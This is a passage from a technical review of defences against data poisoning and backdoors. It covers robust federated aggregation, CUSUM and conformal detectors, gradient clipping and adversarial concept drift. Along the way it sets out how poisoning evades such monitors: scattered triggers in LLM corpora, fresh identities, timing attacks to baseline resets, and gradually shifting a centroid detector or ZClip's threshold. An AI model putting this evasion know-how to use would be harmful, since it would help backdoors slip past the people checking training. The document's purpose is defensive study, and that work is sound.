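The tests used three image datasets and 20 clients, half of them selected in each round. Compared with plain averaging, with 30% malicious clients, STAR-FL reduced attack success from 100% to 3.6% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), from 77.5% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 52% to 7% on CIFAR-100. It also lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Tabassum and Wu do not report how many malicious clients the system caught or how many honest ones it excluded.

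The client history seems to contribute little to these results. With 10% malicious clients, the sign rule alone gave an attack success rate of 1.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10, while the complete system gave 2.3% and 3.2%. The history check also depends on how consistently the attacker behaves. In the main tests on both datasets, attackers poisoned their data only in every third round, so their updates changed abruptly. A client that poisons every round would be consistent with its own past, whereas SafeguardSGD would accumulate that client's bias.

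Tabassum and Wu tested attackers who poisoned every round, added noise and used several triggers, and attack success stayed at 3.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.3% on CIFAR-10. But these attackers did not adjust their updates to the system's scores, and the sign rule, rather than the history check, may have stopped them.

### Honest clients that look unusual

Averaging over rounds exposes any lasting difference, whatever its cause. An honest client whose data shift its gradient by 0.3 standard deviations will stand out after 100 rounds as clearly as an attacker with the same shift. The theory behind momentum and SafeguardSGD avoids this problem by assuming that all honest workers draw from the same data.

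FedMAST's false rejections fell heavily on a few clients. Five groups of client data accounted for 6.5% of appearances by honest clients but 33.2% of false rejections, and the server rejected their updates 69.2% of the time. In a test with more uneven data, it rejected updates from five recurring honest clients 83% of the time. Their mix of labels was fairly typical, so an operator couldn't easily predict which clients would be rejected most often. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it may not show whether the model had lost information found only in those clients' data.

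Uneven data also helps the attacker. When 30% of clients were malicious and the data was divided more unevenly, attack success against STAR-FL rose to 20.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 42.7%, compared with 72.6% when clients had similar data.

### New identities and hidden updates

All of these histories depend on each worker keeping the same identity from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different workers can be Byzantine in each round, their lower bound applies to every method, including methods with memory. They suggest registering participants in advance, which also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. SafeguardSGD can tolerate some exchange of identities if it restores all workers at the end of each long window. In one test, it remained accurate when it did this every six passes through the data.

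FedMAST would be more exposed to attackers who change identities, although Subramanian and colleagues did not test this. An attacker who took a new identity after every four appearances would never receive a drift score, which was almost the only score that detected LGA. An attacker can also use fake identities to gain a majority, and the reference worker in SafeguardSGD could then be malicious.

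Secure aggregation protects clients' privacy by encrypting their updates so that the server can calculate the sum without seeing any single update. SafeguardSGD, FedMAST and STAR-FL need the separate updates, so they cannot work with it. Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, and each worker stores its own momentum, so the server needs no record of it. But if clients clip their own updates before encryption, the system also needs a way to check that an attacker has not skipped the clipping.

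### Web domains and data suppliers as contributors

A developer with a central corpus could treat each web domain or data supplier as a client and add up the scores of its documents over the run. None of the four papers tests this, so how well it would work can only be inferred. The program would have to store a source label with every document, which takes little storage, and score each document, for example with the ghost dot-product.

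The earlier formula for batch averages, mk/√B, shows when this would work. Here B is the number of documents from one domain, and m is how many of them are poisoned. The table gives the formula's values for 250 poisoned documents that each score k = 10 standard deviations above normal.

| Where the poison is | Shift in the domain's average |
|---|---|
| One domain with 10,000 documents | 25 standard deviations |
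| One domain with 1 million documents | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 250 domains with 1,000 documents each, one poisoned in each | 0.3 standard deviations per domain |

The first domain would be easy to find. The second would not, because about 600 of 100,000 clean domains would show a shift of 2.5 or more by chance. In the last case, grouping by domain would hide the poison. An attacker who posts comments on many websites, as in the study by Graf and colleagues, would produce this pattern, and the domain names would identify the sites' owners instead of the attacker.

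Domains also differ much more than the clients in these experiments do. A medical site and a gaming forum will produce different gradients even if neither is poisoned, so comparing each domain with its own past would probably work better than comparing it with other domains. That method would miss a domain that contained poison from the start, and an attacker can register new domains cheaply.

Contracted data suppliers more closely resemble registered workers. There are few of them, the developer knows who they are, and they may deliver data repeatedly. If a supplier's documents begin to push the model in a new direction, it would be reasonable to inspect that supplier more closely. The developer can detect such a change only if it trains on the supplier's deliveries in the order they arrive or scores each delivery separately.

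## Applying streaming anomaly detectors to training signals

An operator who scores each document, client or checkpoint needs a rule for deciding when a change in the scores should raise an alarm. Engineers already use such rules to monitor factories, computer networks and sensors. A streaming detector processes each measurement once, as it arrives, and usually keeps only a small summary of the past. The table lists six kinds of streaming detector that an operator could connect to a training run.

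| Detector | Input | What it stores | Alarm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running z-score | One number per step | A running mean and variance | The number is far from the recent mean |
| CUSUM | One number per step | One running total | The total passes a limit |
| Conformal martingale | Any data the operator can score | All past scores | The accumulated evidence passes a limit |
| Random trees | Several numbers per document | A fixed set of trees | Earlier documents with similar values were rare |
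| Matrix sketch | A long vector per document | A small matrix | The vector does not fit the main directions of earlier ones |
| Streaming robust mean | A long vector per document | A few vectors | None of its own |

### Running z-scores

A running z-score compares each measurement with the average of recent ones. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, use it to prevent loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that can ruin a pretraining run. Their input is the gradient norm, the length of the whole batch's gradient. With g_t for the norm at step t, the program calculates

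$$z_t = \frac{g_t - \mu_{t-1}}{\sigma_{t-1}}$$

and then updates the running mean and variance:

$$\mu_t = \alpha\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)g_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \alpha\sigma_{t-1}^2 + (1-\alpha)(g_t-\mu_t)^2$$

With the default α of 0.97, the program averages the mean and variance over roughly the last 33 steps, and their starting values come from the first 25 steps of training. When z is above 2.5, the program shrinks the gradient to a norm of μ + (2.5²/z)σ. For example, if the mean is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.02 and a batch has a norm of 0.40, then z is 10 and the program reduces the norm to 0.2125. It updates the mean and variance with the reduced norm, so that one spike does not make the next look normal.

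Kumar and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. At one learning rate, they counted 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with a fixed limit on the gradient norm, and none with ZClip. ZClip had almost no effect on training speed. They did not test ZClip on poisoned data.

ZClip raises no alarm, but an operator could log each step where z passes the threshold. If gradient norms were normally distributed, about one clean step in 160 would exceed a threshold of 2.5, which is far too many. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but their rate would then depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable. Kumar and colleagues found that gradient norms early in training had heavier tails than a normal distribution and failed a statistical test of normality. Norms from around step 3,100 passed the test only narrowly.

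A running mean also adapts to lasting changes, including those that poison causes. If poison permanently raises the gradient norm by half a standard deviation, a running mean with α at 0.97 absorbs half of the rise after 23 steps and 95% after 100. On normally distributed data, the attack would add only about 0.4 flags to the usual number before the mean adjusted. An attack that builds up over 1,000 steps, like the preparation in accumulative poisoning, could pass without producing any unusual z-score.

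### A spike rule over a whole training run

In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They released it with all its training data and code so that outsiders can repeat any training step exactly. They also published gradient norm statistics for the full run of 80,957 steps, which show how often a simple monitor reacts when there is no known attack.

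Donaghy and colleagues' training program skips five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeds 5. Two batches activated this rule, one at step 1,782 with a norm of 5.78 and one at step 43,737 with a norm of 6.88. The highest norm, 7.06, came at step 247 but didn't activate the rule, probably because it was switched off that early. The researchers think isolated jumps like these come from odd batches, such as those with very repetitive text, rather than from unstable training.

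With only two activations in a run, someone could investigate both. But the limit of 5 is 39 times the median norm of 0.129, so the rule would miss most poison. For most of the run, each batch held 1,152 sequences. If the batch norm came entirely from random differences between sequences, a typical sequence would have a gradient norm of about 0.129 × √1,152, or 4.4, and the real figure is probably lower. One poisoned sequence with a gradient of that size would change the batch norm by at most 4.4/1,152, or 0.004. Even if all 1,152 sequences were poisoned and their gradients pointed in the same direction, the batch norm would be only about 4.4, just below the limit.

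A lower limit would be more useful against fully poisoned batches. After warm-up, only 33 steps had a norm above 2, so an operator who set the limit there could read a sample from each flagged batch. ZClip would also react to a norm of 4.4, but it would only shorten the gradient, so the model would still take a step in the poisoned direction. Skipping updates offers better protection. The fastest attack by Souly and colleagues used four poisoned batches in a row, and a five-step skip starting with the first would discard all four.

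Both monitors were designed to keep training stable. They do this well because instability tends to produce very large gradients, but a backdoor can form without gradients that large.

### Adding up small deviations

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is better at detecting small, lasting changes. It keeps a running total S of how far each measurement x exceeds its normal value:

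$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The operator first rescales the measurements so that clean ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the allowance k makes the running total S tend to fall on clean data, and taking the maximum with zero keeps S from going negative. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. The chart compares every measurement with a fixed baseline, so a lasting shift is not absorbed into the baseline as it would be with a running z-score.

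For example, if k is 0.25 and the measurements are 0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 1.2 and 0.6, the totals after each one are 0, 0.65, 0.10, 1.05 and 1.40. No single measurement is remarkable, but the total rises overall because most of the measurements are above 0.25.

The best k is half the shift the operator wants to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). A small k suits small shifts but makes the chart slower to react to large ones. The limit h then sets the interval between false alarms. An approximation by the statistician Douglas Hawkins gives this interval and the average detection delay for any k and h, typically to within 3%.

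Suppose an operator wants to detect a rise of half a standard deviation in a signal with independent, normally distributed values. With k at 0.25 and h at about 15.4, false alarms occur every 31,600 steps on average. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever a single measurement is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, produces false alarms equally often. The table compares how long each method takes to detect a lasting shift.

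| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average delay, CUSUM | Average delay, 4-sigma threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 steps | 4,300 steps |
| 1 | 21 steps | 740 steps |
| 2 | 9 steps | 44 steps |
| 4 | 5 steps | 2 steps |

The first row is easy to check. After the shift, S rises by an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per step, so it needs about 60 steps to reach 15.4. A single measurement passes the threshold only if chance adds another 3.5 standard deviations to the shift, which happens about once in 4,300 steps. (The theoretical formula ln γ/I gives 83 steps for this case. It is accurate only for extremely long false-alarm intervals, and here it overestimates the delay.)

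The last row matters for fully poisoned batches, where an alarm after five steps is too late. An operator could run a CUSUM chart and a single-step threshold on the same signal, since both need almost no computation.

Almost any signal from the previous sections could be the input, including the average loss, the dot product with a trusted example, the discrepancy from an older checkpoint, or the number of flagged documents in each batch. But the large advantage in the first row is possible only if the measurements are independent and the shift lasts.

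### Correlated signals

Successive measurements from a training run are rarely independent, because the model changes little from one step to the next and neighbouring batches may contain similar data. If the signal is high at one step, it tends to be high at the next, so S can climb a long way without any attack.

Suppose each measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further step. A long sum then has three times the variance of a sum of independent values. By a rough calculation, the false-alarm interval falls from 31,600 steps to a few hundred. The operator can restore the original interval by raising h to about 40, but the average delay for the half-deviation shift grows from 58 steps to about 150. That is still much faster than the single-step threshold, as long as the operator has measured the correlation correctly.

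Slower changes are harder to correct for. In the run by Donaghy and colleagues, the training loss averaged over 2,000 steps was 2.56 after 150 billion tokens, 2.66 after 250 billion and 2.56 again after 300 billion. They attribute such swings to changes in the data mixture, because the loss on a fixed set of held-out text fell throughout. A CUSUM chart with its baseline set at 150 billion tokens would probably have raised an alarm. In one of their earlier runs, the gradient norm began to climb steadily around step 25,000 because of a fault in the low-precision arithmetic. An alarm would have been useful there, but the operator could not have determined from the chart whether the cause was a software fault or poison.

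### Poison that comes and goes

Scattered poison causes no lasting shift in the batch average. In the earlier example of 250 documents spread over 130,000 steps, each poisoned document raises the average by 0.22 standard deviations for a single step. This is less than the allowance of 0.25, so S still tends to fall at that step.

Using the highest document score in each batch as the input makes the poisoned document visible, but CUSUM is the wrong tool for this signal. If the document raises the signal by 10 standard deviations, S rises by 9.75, well short of the alarm threshold of 15.4, and falls back to zero over about the next 40 steps. A 4-sigma threshold would detect the document immediately, but it would also flag every other strange document in the corpus.

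An operator could instead apply CUSUM to the number of flagged documents at each step. Suppose a detector flags every poisoned document and one clean document in a million. The flag rate then roughly doubles when poisoning starts. If CUSUM is set to allow one false alarm per 130,000 steps, the theoretical formula gives a delay of about 16,000 steps. The model would have trained on about 32 poisoned documents by then, which would be early enough. But if the detector flags one clean document in 100,000, the delay is longer than the whole run. GradSentry's false-positive rate was well above one in 100,000, so CUSUM cannot make up for the weakness of current document scores.

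### A CUSUM test on poisoned data

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* directly tests CUSUM against poisoning. The target is a world model that controls simulated robots. Its developer fine-tunes it on 5,000 recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action and the next state. The attacker changes the next state in 10% of the transitions so that the robots will later plan badly.

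The defender has a clean copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The input x_t is the distance between the recorded next state and the one this model predicts. The defender subtracts the median distance in clean data from x_t and sets k in proportion to the typical deviation from that median. Each recording's score is the highest value S reaches during the recording. The defender chooses a limit that should flag 5% of clean recordings.

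The attacker sets a stealth weight between 0 and 1. A higher weight keeps the changes closer in size to the clean model's ordinary prediction errors, but usually reduces the damage. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned recording scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Stealth weight | AUC | Poisoned recordings caught | Clean recordings flagged |
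|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Pushing an object | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Walking | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Walking | 0.5 | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| Walking | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

CUSUM detected the crudest attack often enough to be useful on one task, but was close to chance in every other case. The figures for walking are especially uncertain because they come from only ten clean and ten poisoned recordings.

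The stealthier attacks still did modest harm. With a weight of 0.9, the robot's average reward on the pushing task fell from 1,784 to 1,641. On the walking task, it fell from 868 to 775 with a weight of 0.99, at which CUSUM again caught only 10% of the poisoned recordings. Lower weights generally caused more damage, so the detector at least makes the most harmful attacks riskier.

This was a difficult test for CUSUM because the attacker knew the clean model and limited the changes using the same kind of prediction error that the defender measured. A pushing recording also has only 100 steps, with about ten poisoned transitions on average, so there is little time for evidence to build up.

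In other ways the test was easier than monitoring a training run. The defender screened the recordings before fine-tuning began, so the model that produced the scores never changed. The defender also had thousands of clean transitions to set the limit. Nobody had to stop a run because of an alarm, and the results don't include a detection delay.

The same paper tested a defence that repeatedly discards the transitions with the largest prediction errors during fine-tuning and trains on the rest. In one set of walking experiments, the defence made the attack more damaging, lowering the average reward from 521 to 183, although results varied widely between episodes. The researchers suspect that the poisoned transitions had smaller errors than some of the clean ones, so the defence discarded useful clean data.

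### Betting against the clean data

CUSUM requires a known distribution for clean measurements. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2020) reviews conformal martingales, which assume only that clean examples are exchangeable, so they can work with images or text as well as single numbers.

At each step, the program gives the new example and all earlier ones a non-conformity score, and calculates the new example's p-value from its rank, as in the conformal test by Esfandiari and colleagues. Ties are broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program then places imaginary bets that they are not. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a function of the p-value, such as

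$$f(p) = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

This function averages 1 over evenly spread p-values, so the bet is fair when the data are clean. The capital grows if small p-values are too common. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5, and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. The four p-values 0.64, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01 would turn a capital of 1 into about 39.

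If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the run lasts.

Vovk applied a more elaborate betting strategy to 9,298 scanned handwritten digits in their original order. The capital rose to about 5 × 10¹⁸, and he judged that a digit classifier would clearly have needed retraining after about 2,400 digits. When he shuffled the same digits, the capital ended at 0.014. Nobody had poisoned this dataset, so the result shows how sensitive the method is to ordinary changes in data.

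Long clean periods cause a different problem, because the capital shrinks while the data is clean. With κ at 0.5, it typically falls by about 18% per clean step, reaching around 10⁻⁸⁴ after 1,000 steps. If an attack starts then, the capital has to recover from that loss before the detector raises an alarm. Vovk describes a conformal version of CUSUM that compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. Its false-alarm interval is at least c steps, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of any false alarm.

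*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that both versions can still be slow. In one example, the original method's delay is at least 9% of the time before the change, so a change after 100,000 steps would take about 9,000 steps to detect. In another, the CUSUM version's delay grows with the square root of the false-alarm interval. The paper's new method starts a new bet at every step and combines the results. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, which the paper proves is the best possible rate for late changes. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the new method was up to 350 times faster than the original.

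Neither paper tests poisoning, and both assume that clean observations are independent and come from a single distribution. A model's loss changes during training, which breaks this assumption, so an operator would have to score every document with a fixed older checkpoint.

A conformal martingale would be useless against poison shuffled into a corpus before training. Shuffling makes every order of the documents equally likely, whether or not some are poisoned, so the data remain exchangeable. The guarantee that limits false alarms to 5% therefore also limits the chance of detecting the attack to 5%, whatever share of the corpus is poisoned.

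The method is better suited to poison that starts partway through a stream, such as when a supplier's later deliveries differ from its earlier ones. It could also detect some of the reordering attacks by Shumailov and colleagues, which change only the order of clean data. Sorting examples by loss breaks exchangeability, so an operator who scored them with a separate fixed model would see long runs of high or low p-values.

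### Several signals at once

The detectors described so far reduce each step or example to one number. Random trees can combine several numbers, such as a document's loss, its gradient norm and its dot product with a trusted example. A document might then stand out because the combination is rare, even if each value is ordinary.

Half-space trees split the range of a randomly chosen signal in half, then split each half again using another random choice, and so on. The detector counts how many documents from a recent window fall into each region. For example, if three rounds of splitting create eight regions of equal size, a window of 800 documents spread evenly would put 100 in each. If a new document lands in a region that received only two, the tree scores it as unusual. The detector averages this score over many trees. When the window ends, it replaces the old counts with new ones.

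A random-cut forest builds each tree from a random sample of earlier documents, cutting the space at random until each document is separated from the rest. Isolating an outlier usually takes few cuts. The program scores a new document by how much each tree would change without it, and flags the document if its average score across all trees is high. In both methods, memory use depends on the number and size of the trees, not on the length of the run.

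It is unclear how well either detector would separate poisoned documents from ones that are merely unusual. Both would also adapt to poison that arrives in large groups. After one fully poisoned batch enters the counts or the sample, the region around it no longer looks empty, so the next such batch gets a more normal score.

A matrix sketch can summarise much longer vectors, such as gradients shortened by random projection. Frequent Directions, a well-known method, keeps a matrix with a small number of rows, ℓ. It adds each new vector as a row until the matrix is full. It then rotates the rows to lie along the main directions of variation and shrinks them until at least one becomes zero, freeing space for new vectors. This shrinking removes rare directions but keeps those that many vectors share.

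An operator could flag a document if a large part of its gradient lies outside the main directions. The operator could instead score documents along a main direction, which would be a streaming version of spectral signatures. With 50 rows and gradients shortened to 1,000 numbers, the sketch takes about 200 kilobytes.

However, a sketch with ℓ rows can lose any direction that accounts for less than about 1/ℓ of the vectors' total squared length, or 2% with 50 rows. If 250 poisoned documents among 260 million have gradients of ordinary length, they contribute about 0.0001% of the total, so the sketch would lose their shared direction. The direction could well survive in a spam filter where 10% of messages are poisoned and push the model the same way. As with trees, how well a sketch would detect real attacks is uncertain, and older rows become less relevant as the model changes.

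### Averages that resist outliers

Robust statistics can limit the influence of poison without identifying which examples are poisoned. In the linear regression example at the start of this report, the four gradients were −1, −4, −9 and +14. Their average is 0, but their median is −2.5, so a model updated with the median would still move in the right direction.

Taking the median of each parameter separately works less well when there are many parameters, because small errors in each one add up. Outliers can't move the average far without also stretching the data in some direction, so better methods find that direction, give less weight to points far along it, and repeat. Earlier versions with good guarantees needed the whole dataset in memory. According to *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023), storage needs had held back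 their use against data poisoning.

Their algorithm reads the data only once. For vectors with d entries, it stores little more than d numbers, where earlier methods needed at least d². It keeps only a short list of filters, each of which describes a direction and how strongly to reduce the weight of points along it. To build the next filter, it applies the existing ones to new examples from the stream and uses the reweighted examples.

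If a share ε of the data is corrupt, the error in the estimated average is at most proportional to √ε, however many entries the vectors have. But the algorithm needs about d²/ε examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of entries in each vector. With gradients shortened to 1,000 numbers and 1% poison, that is 100 million documents, or 50,000 steps of 2,000 documents each. The model would change so much in that time that no single average would describe its gradients. The algorithm is far more practical for a small learner with ten features and 10% poison, which would need roughly 1,000 examples.

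Diakonikolas and colleagues prove these guarantees but do not test the algorithm on poisoning attacks. The algorithm also has no built-in alarm. An operator could add one that goes off when the robust average differs from the ordinary average by more than usual, which might reveal an attempt to change the model's overall behavior.

A scattered backdoor would leave almost no such difference. If 250 documents in 260 million lie 10 standard deviations from the rest, they move the overall average by about 0.00001 standard deviations, while the robust average is only guaranteed to be accurate to within about 0.001. The backdoor still succeeds because few clean documents contain the trigger, so training on the clean data does almost nothing to counteract it.

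## Normal change in training, and poison aimed at the detector

A streaming detector compares each new measurement with a record of what is normal. During training, this record has to be updated because the model, and often the data, keeps changing. Updating it too slowly causes false alarms during ordinary training, but if it follows the data closely, an attacker who supplies some of the data can gradually shift what the detector treats as normal.

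### How signals move without an attack

Most developers raise the learning rate briefly at the start of a run and then lower it. This schedule mainly affects signals that measure how much the model changes. If the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the estimated effect of a training example on the loss on trusted data also falls to a tenth, even if the gradients stay the same. The current model also moves away from its earlier checkpoints more slowly, so discrepancies between them tend to shrink. A threshold that suited the peak learning rate could then miss poison.

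The measurements change as the loss falls. In the earlier linear regression example, where the correct value of θ is 2, the three clean examples have gradients of −1, −4 and −9 when θ is 1. When θ reaches 1.9, these gradients are −0.1, −0.4 and −0.9. Suppose the operator set a limit of 10 on gradient size early in training, so that clean examples would pass. At θ = 1.9, the poisoned example (2, 0) also passes, because its gradient is 7.6, even though that is more than eight times the size of the largest clean one.

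Developers may also change the data mixture during a run, for example by adding more code or mathematics. The average loss, the gradient norm and the number of flagged documents can all jump at that step. A new topic affects fewer documents. For example, the first reports of an unexpected event may have a high loss and unusual gradients, and both become more typical as the model trains on similar reports. Poisoned documents that share a trigger can produce the same pattern.

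| Cause | Signals that move most | A more stable comparison | Known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Discrepancy from a recent checkpoint, estimated effect on a trusted loss | Gradients before scaling by the learning rate | Yes |
| Falling loss | Loss, gradient size, discrepancy from a fixed checkpoint | Scores from a model that no longer trains | Roughly |
| New data mixture | Average loss, gradient norm, number of flags | Loss on a fixed set of held-out text | Usually |
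| New topics | Loss and gradient direction of the documents concerned | Batch averages, if the topic is rare | No |

An operator can start a new baseline at each planned change, but by Huang and Veeravalli's formula this can require thousands of clean steps. An attacker who knew the schedule could start poisoning the data during that period. Thoroughly shuffling a pretraining corpus spreads each topic over the whole run, which mostly avoids sudden new topics. A model that learns from a live stream doesn't have this protection.

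### Valid and adversarial drift

In research on data streams, concept drift is a change in the data that a model should adapt to. Many drift detectors respond in two stages. After a warning, the program stores recent examples and trains a new classifier on them in the background. If the change becomes large enough, the new classifier replaces the old one.

Adapting to drift can help an attacker. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) distinguish valid drift, which comes from a real change in the data source, from adversarial drift, which an attacker injects. If poison causes a false drift alarm, the system switches to a classifier trained on the poison. An attacker can also slow the system's adaptation to a real change by injecting contradictory examples, or use up the time of the people who label new data.

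The poison can be separate corrupted examples or groups of examples that form a coherent new pattern. Groups are harder to filter out because an outlier detector looks for isolated points.

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its inputs. For an example with features x and a label y written as a list of zeros and a single one, the reconstruction error is

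$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2 + \sum_k (y_k - \tilde{y}_k)^2}$$

where the marks over x and y denote the network's reconstruction. The program averages this error over a small batch of 25 to 100 examples and fits a straight line to recent averages to estimate their trend. It then tests statistically whether the earlier trend helps to predict the next one. If it does not, the program reports drift.

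The network keeps training on the stream, so poison could corrupt it too. To prevent this, one addition reduces the influence of extreme examples on each update, and another switches off inputs that look like noise.

The experiments used 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples. One attack gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label, and the other injected 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each. The new detector ranked first for robustness on all 12 streams under both attacks, ahead of five established detectors. It also ranked first when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels. The exact scores are hard to interpret because the paper defines them as the share of performance lost but ranks higher scores as better.

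These results measure how well a classifier performs when the detector decides when to replace it. The paper gives no false-alarm rate or detection delay. The attacks were fairly crude, since nobody adapted the poison to the detector. Even 100 groups contain only 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the smallest streams.

Korycki and Krawczyk assume that poison makes up a small share of the data and may come and go, while a real change becomes steadily more common. A detector built on this assumption separates small, irregular changes from large, lasting ones. It could misclassify a small group of real new customers as poison, as FedMAST did with a few honest clients. A patient attacker could also slowly increase the share of poison so that it resembled a real change.

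### When an attacker imitates a real change

Suppose a spam filter receives 500 messages about a new online shop in one week, and users mark them all as wanted. If the shop is real, the filter should learn to accept them. If an attacker controls the user accounts and plans to send fraudulent offers in the shop's name later, the same 500 messages are poison. Every statistic calculated from the messages and labels is the same in both cases, so a detector using only this data will flag the real shop as often as it flags the attack.

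If an attack produces data with the same distribution as some legitimate change, no test on those data alone can tell the two apart. The operator needs other evidence, such as the age of the user accounts or confirmation that the shop exists. Karimireddy and colleagues used the same kind of argument to prove that rules that ignore who sent an update are weak.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes an extreme case called data nullification, in which an attacker who knows enough about the training data imitates legitimate examples so well that malicious and legitimate examples overlap completely. Retraining on the same features cannot separate them, so the operator has to collect new kinds of information. The paper studies attacks on a classifier already in use, but the overlap would be just as serious in training data.

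Most attackers will not imitate a real change perfectly. Sethi and Kantardzic note that adversarial drift depends on the deployed model, because the attacker studies the model before choosing what to send. A change in customers' tastes is unrelated to the model's weak points. A detector may be able to use this difference when an attacker adapts poison to the current model. Memorization Discrepancy is also suited to this case.

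### Moving the centre of normal data

An attacker can also make poison look normal by shifting the reference that the detector compares new examples with. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly an attacker can do this to a simple detector common in computer security. The detector keeps the average c of past examples, called the centroid, and accepts a new example x if it lies within a fixed distance r of c. It adds accepted examples to the average and discards the rest.

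If the detector remembers a fixed number of examples n, one version of the update is

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}(x_i - c_i)$$

If it remembers everything, the divisor grows with each new example, so later examples have less and less influence.

The attacker wants the detector to accept an example that is currently too far from the centroid. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the current centroid and can add data but not change existing data. The detector discards points outside the accepted region, so the attacker's best choice is a point on the edge of the region, in the direction of the target example. The centroid moves slightly, the edge moves with it, and the attacker places the next point on the new edge.

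Suppose a detector monitors a single number. The centroid starts at 0, r is 10 and n is 100. The attacker sends 10, which moves the centroid to 0.1, and then 10.1, which moves it to 0.2. Each further point moves it another 0.1. To make the detector accept a value of 30, the attacker has to move the centroid to 20, which takes 200 points.

Write D for the distance moved, measured in multiples of r. After i attack points, Kloft and Laskov prove that

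$$D = \frac{i}{n} \;\;\text{(fixed window)}, \qquad D \le \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{i}{n}\Big) \;\;\text{(infinite memory)}$$

With infinite memory, the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance.

| Value the attacker wants accepted | Points needed, window of 100 | Points needed, infinite memory after 100 initial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | At least 65 |
| 30 | 200 | At least 639 |
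| 60 | 500 | At least 14,741 |

Infinite memory is secure because the centroid almost stops moving, but this also keeps it from following real changes. If the normal value shifts permanently, a centroid with a window of 100 moves about 63% of the way to the new value after 100 new examples. With infinite memory, a centroid already averaged over 10,000 examples needs about 17,000 more to move as far.

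Changing which old example the detector discards doesn't solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov expected some protection from discarding the stored example closest to the new one, since this keeps the stored set varied. But in simulations the centroid still moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more dimensions.

These calculations keep the acceptance distance r fixed. Kloft and Laskov point out that updating it automatically would open another route for poisoning. ZClip, the gradient-clipping method, updates both its mean and its standard deviation. Suppose an attacker could keep every batch's gradient norm exactly 2.5 standard deviations above the current mean, just low enough to avoid clipping. Under ZClip's formulas, the clipping threshold would rise in 33 steps from 2.5 to about 33 of the original standard deviations above the original mean. Only someone who controlled whole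 batches could do this.

### Limiting the attacker's share

So far the attacker has supplied every new example. Normally, clean examples arrive as well and pull the centroid back. If a share ν of new examples is poisoned and the detector accepts all the clean ones, the expected movement never exceeds

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

however long the attack lasts. With ν at 10% in the one-number example, a poisoned point moves the centroid by 0.1, and nine clean points together pull it back by about 0.09c. These effects balance when c is 1.11, so the attacker can never get a value much above 11.1 accepted. Moving the centroid to 20 would require two-thirds of all new data.

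The formula fails if the detector starts to reject clean examples. Once the centroid has moved far enough, clean examples on the other side fall outside the accepted region and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a second limit. The operator stops the updates and restores a safe version when the share of clean examples that the detector rejects exceeds α. The expected movement is then at most

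$$D \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With ν at 10% and α at 0.5%, the limit for the centroid rises only from 1.11 to 1.17.

This guarantee assumes that the average of the clean data stays the same throughout, so it doesn't cover real drift, which is what makes updates necessary. Drift also increases false positives. If clean values in the example have a standard deviation of 3, a real shift of only 2.3 would push the false-positive rate above 0.5%. The safeguard would then stop the detector from adapting to the drift.

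### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on web server requests recorded over ten days at a research institute. They used 2,950 normal requests and 69 examples of 20 known attacks on server software, and described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Before poisoning, the accepted region covered about 99.9% of normal requests.

In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data, and the detector discarded the stored request closest to each new one. Depending on the type of attack, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the 250 stored requests before the detector accepted a malicious request.

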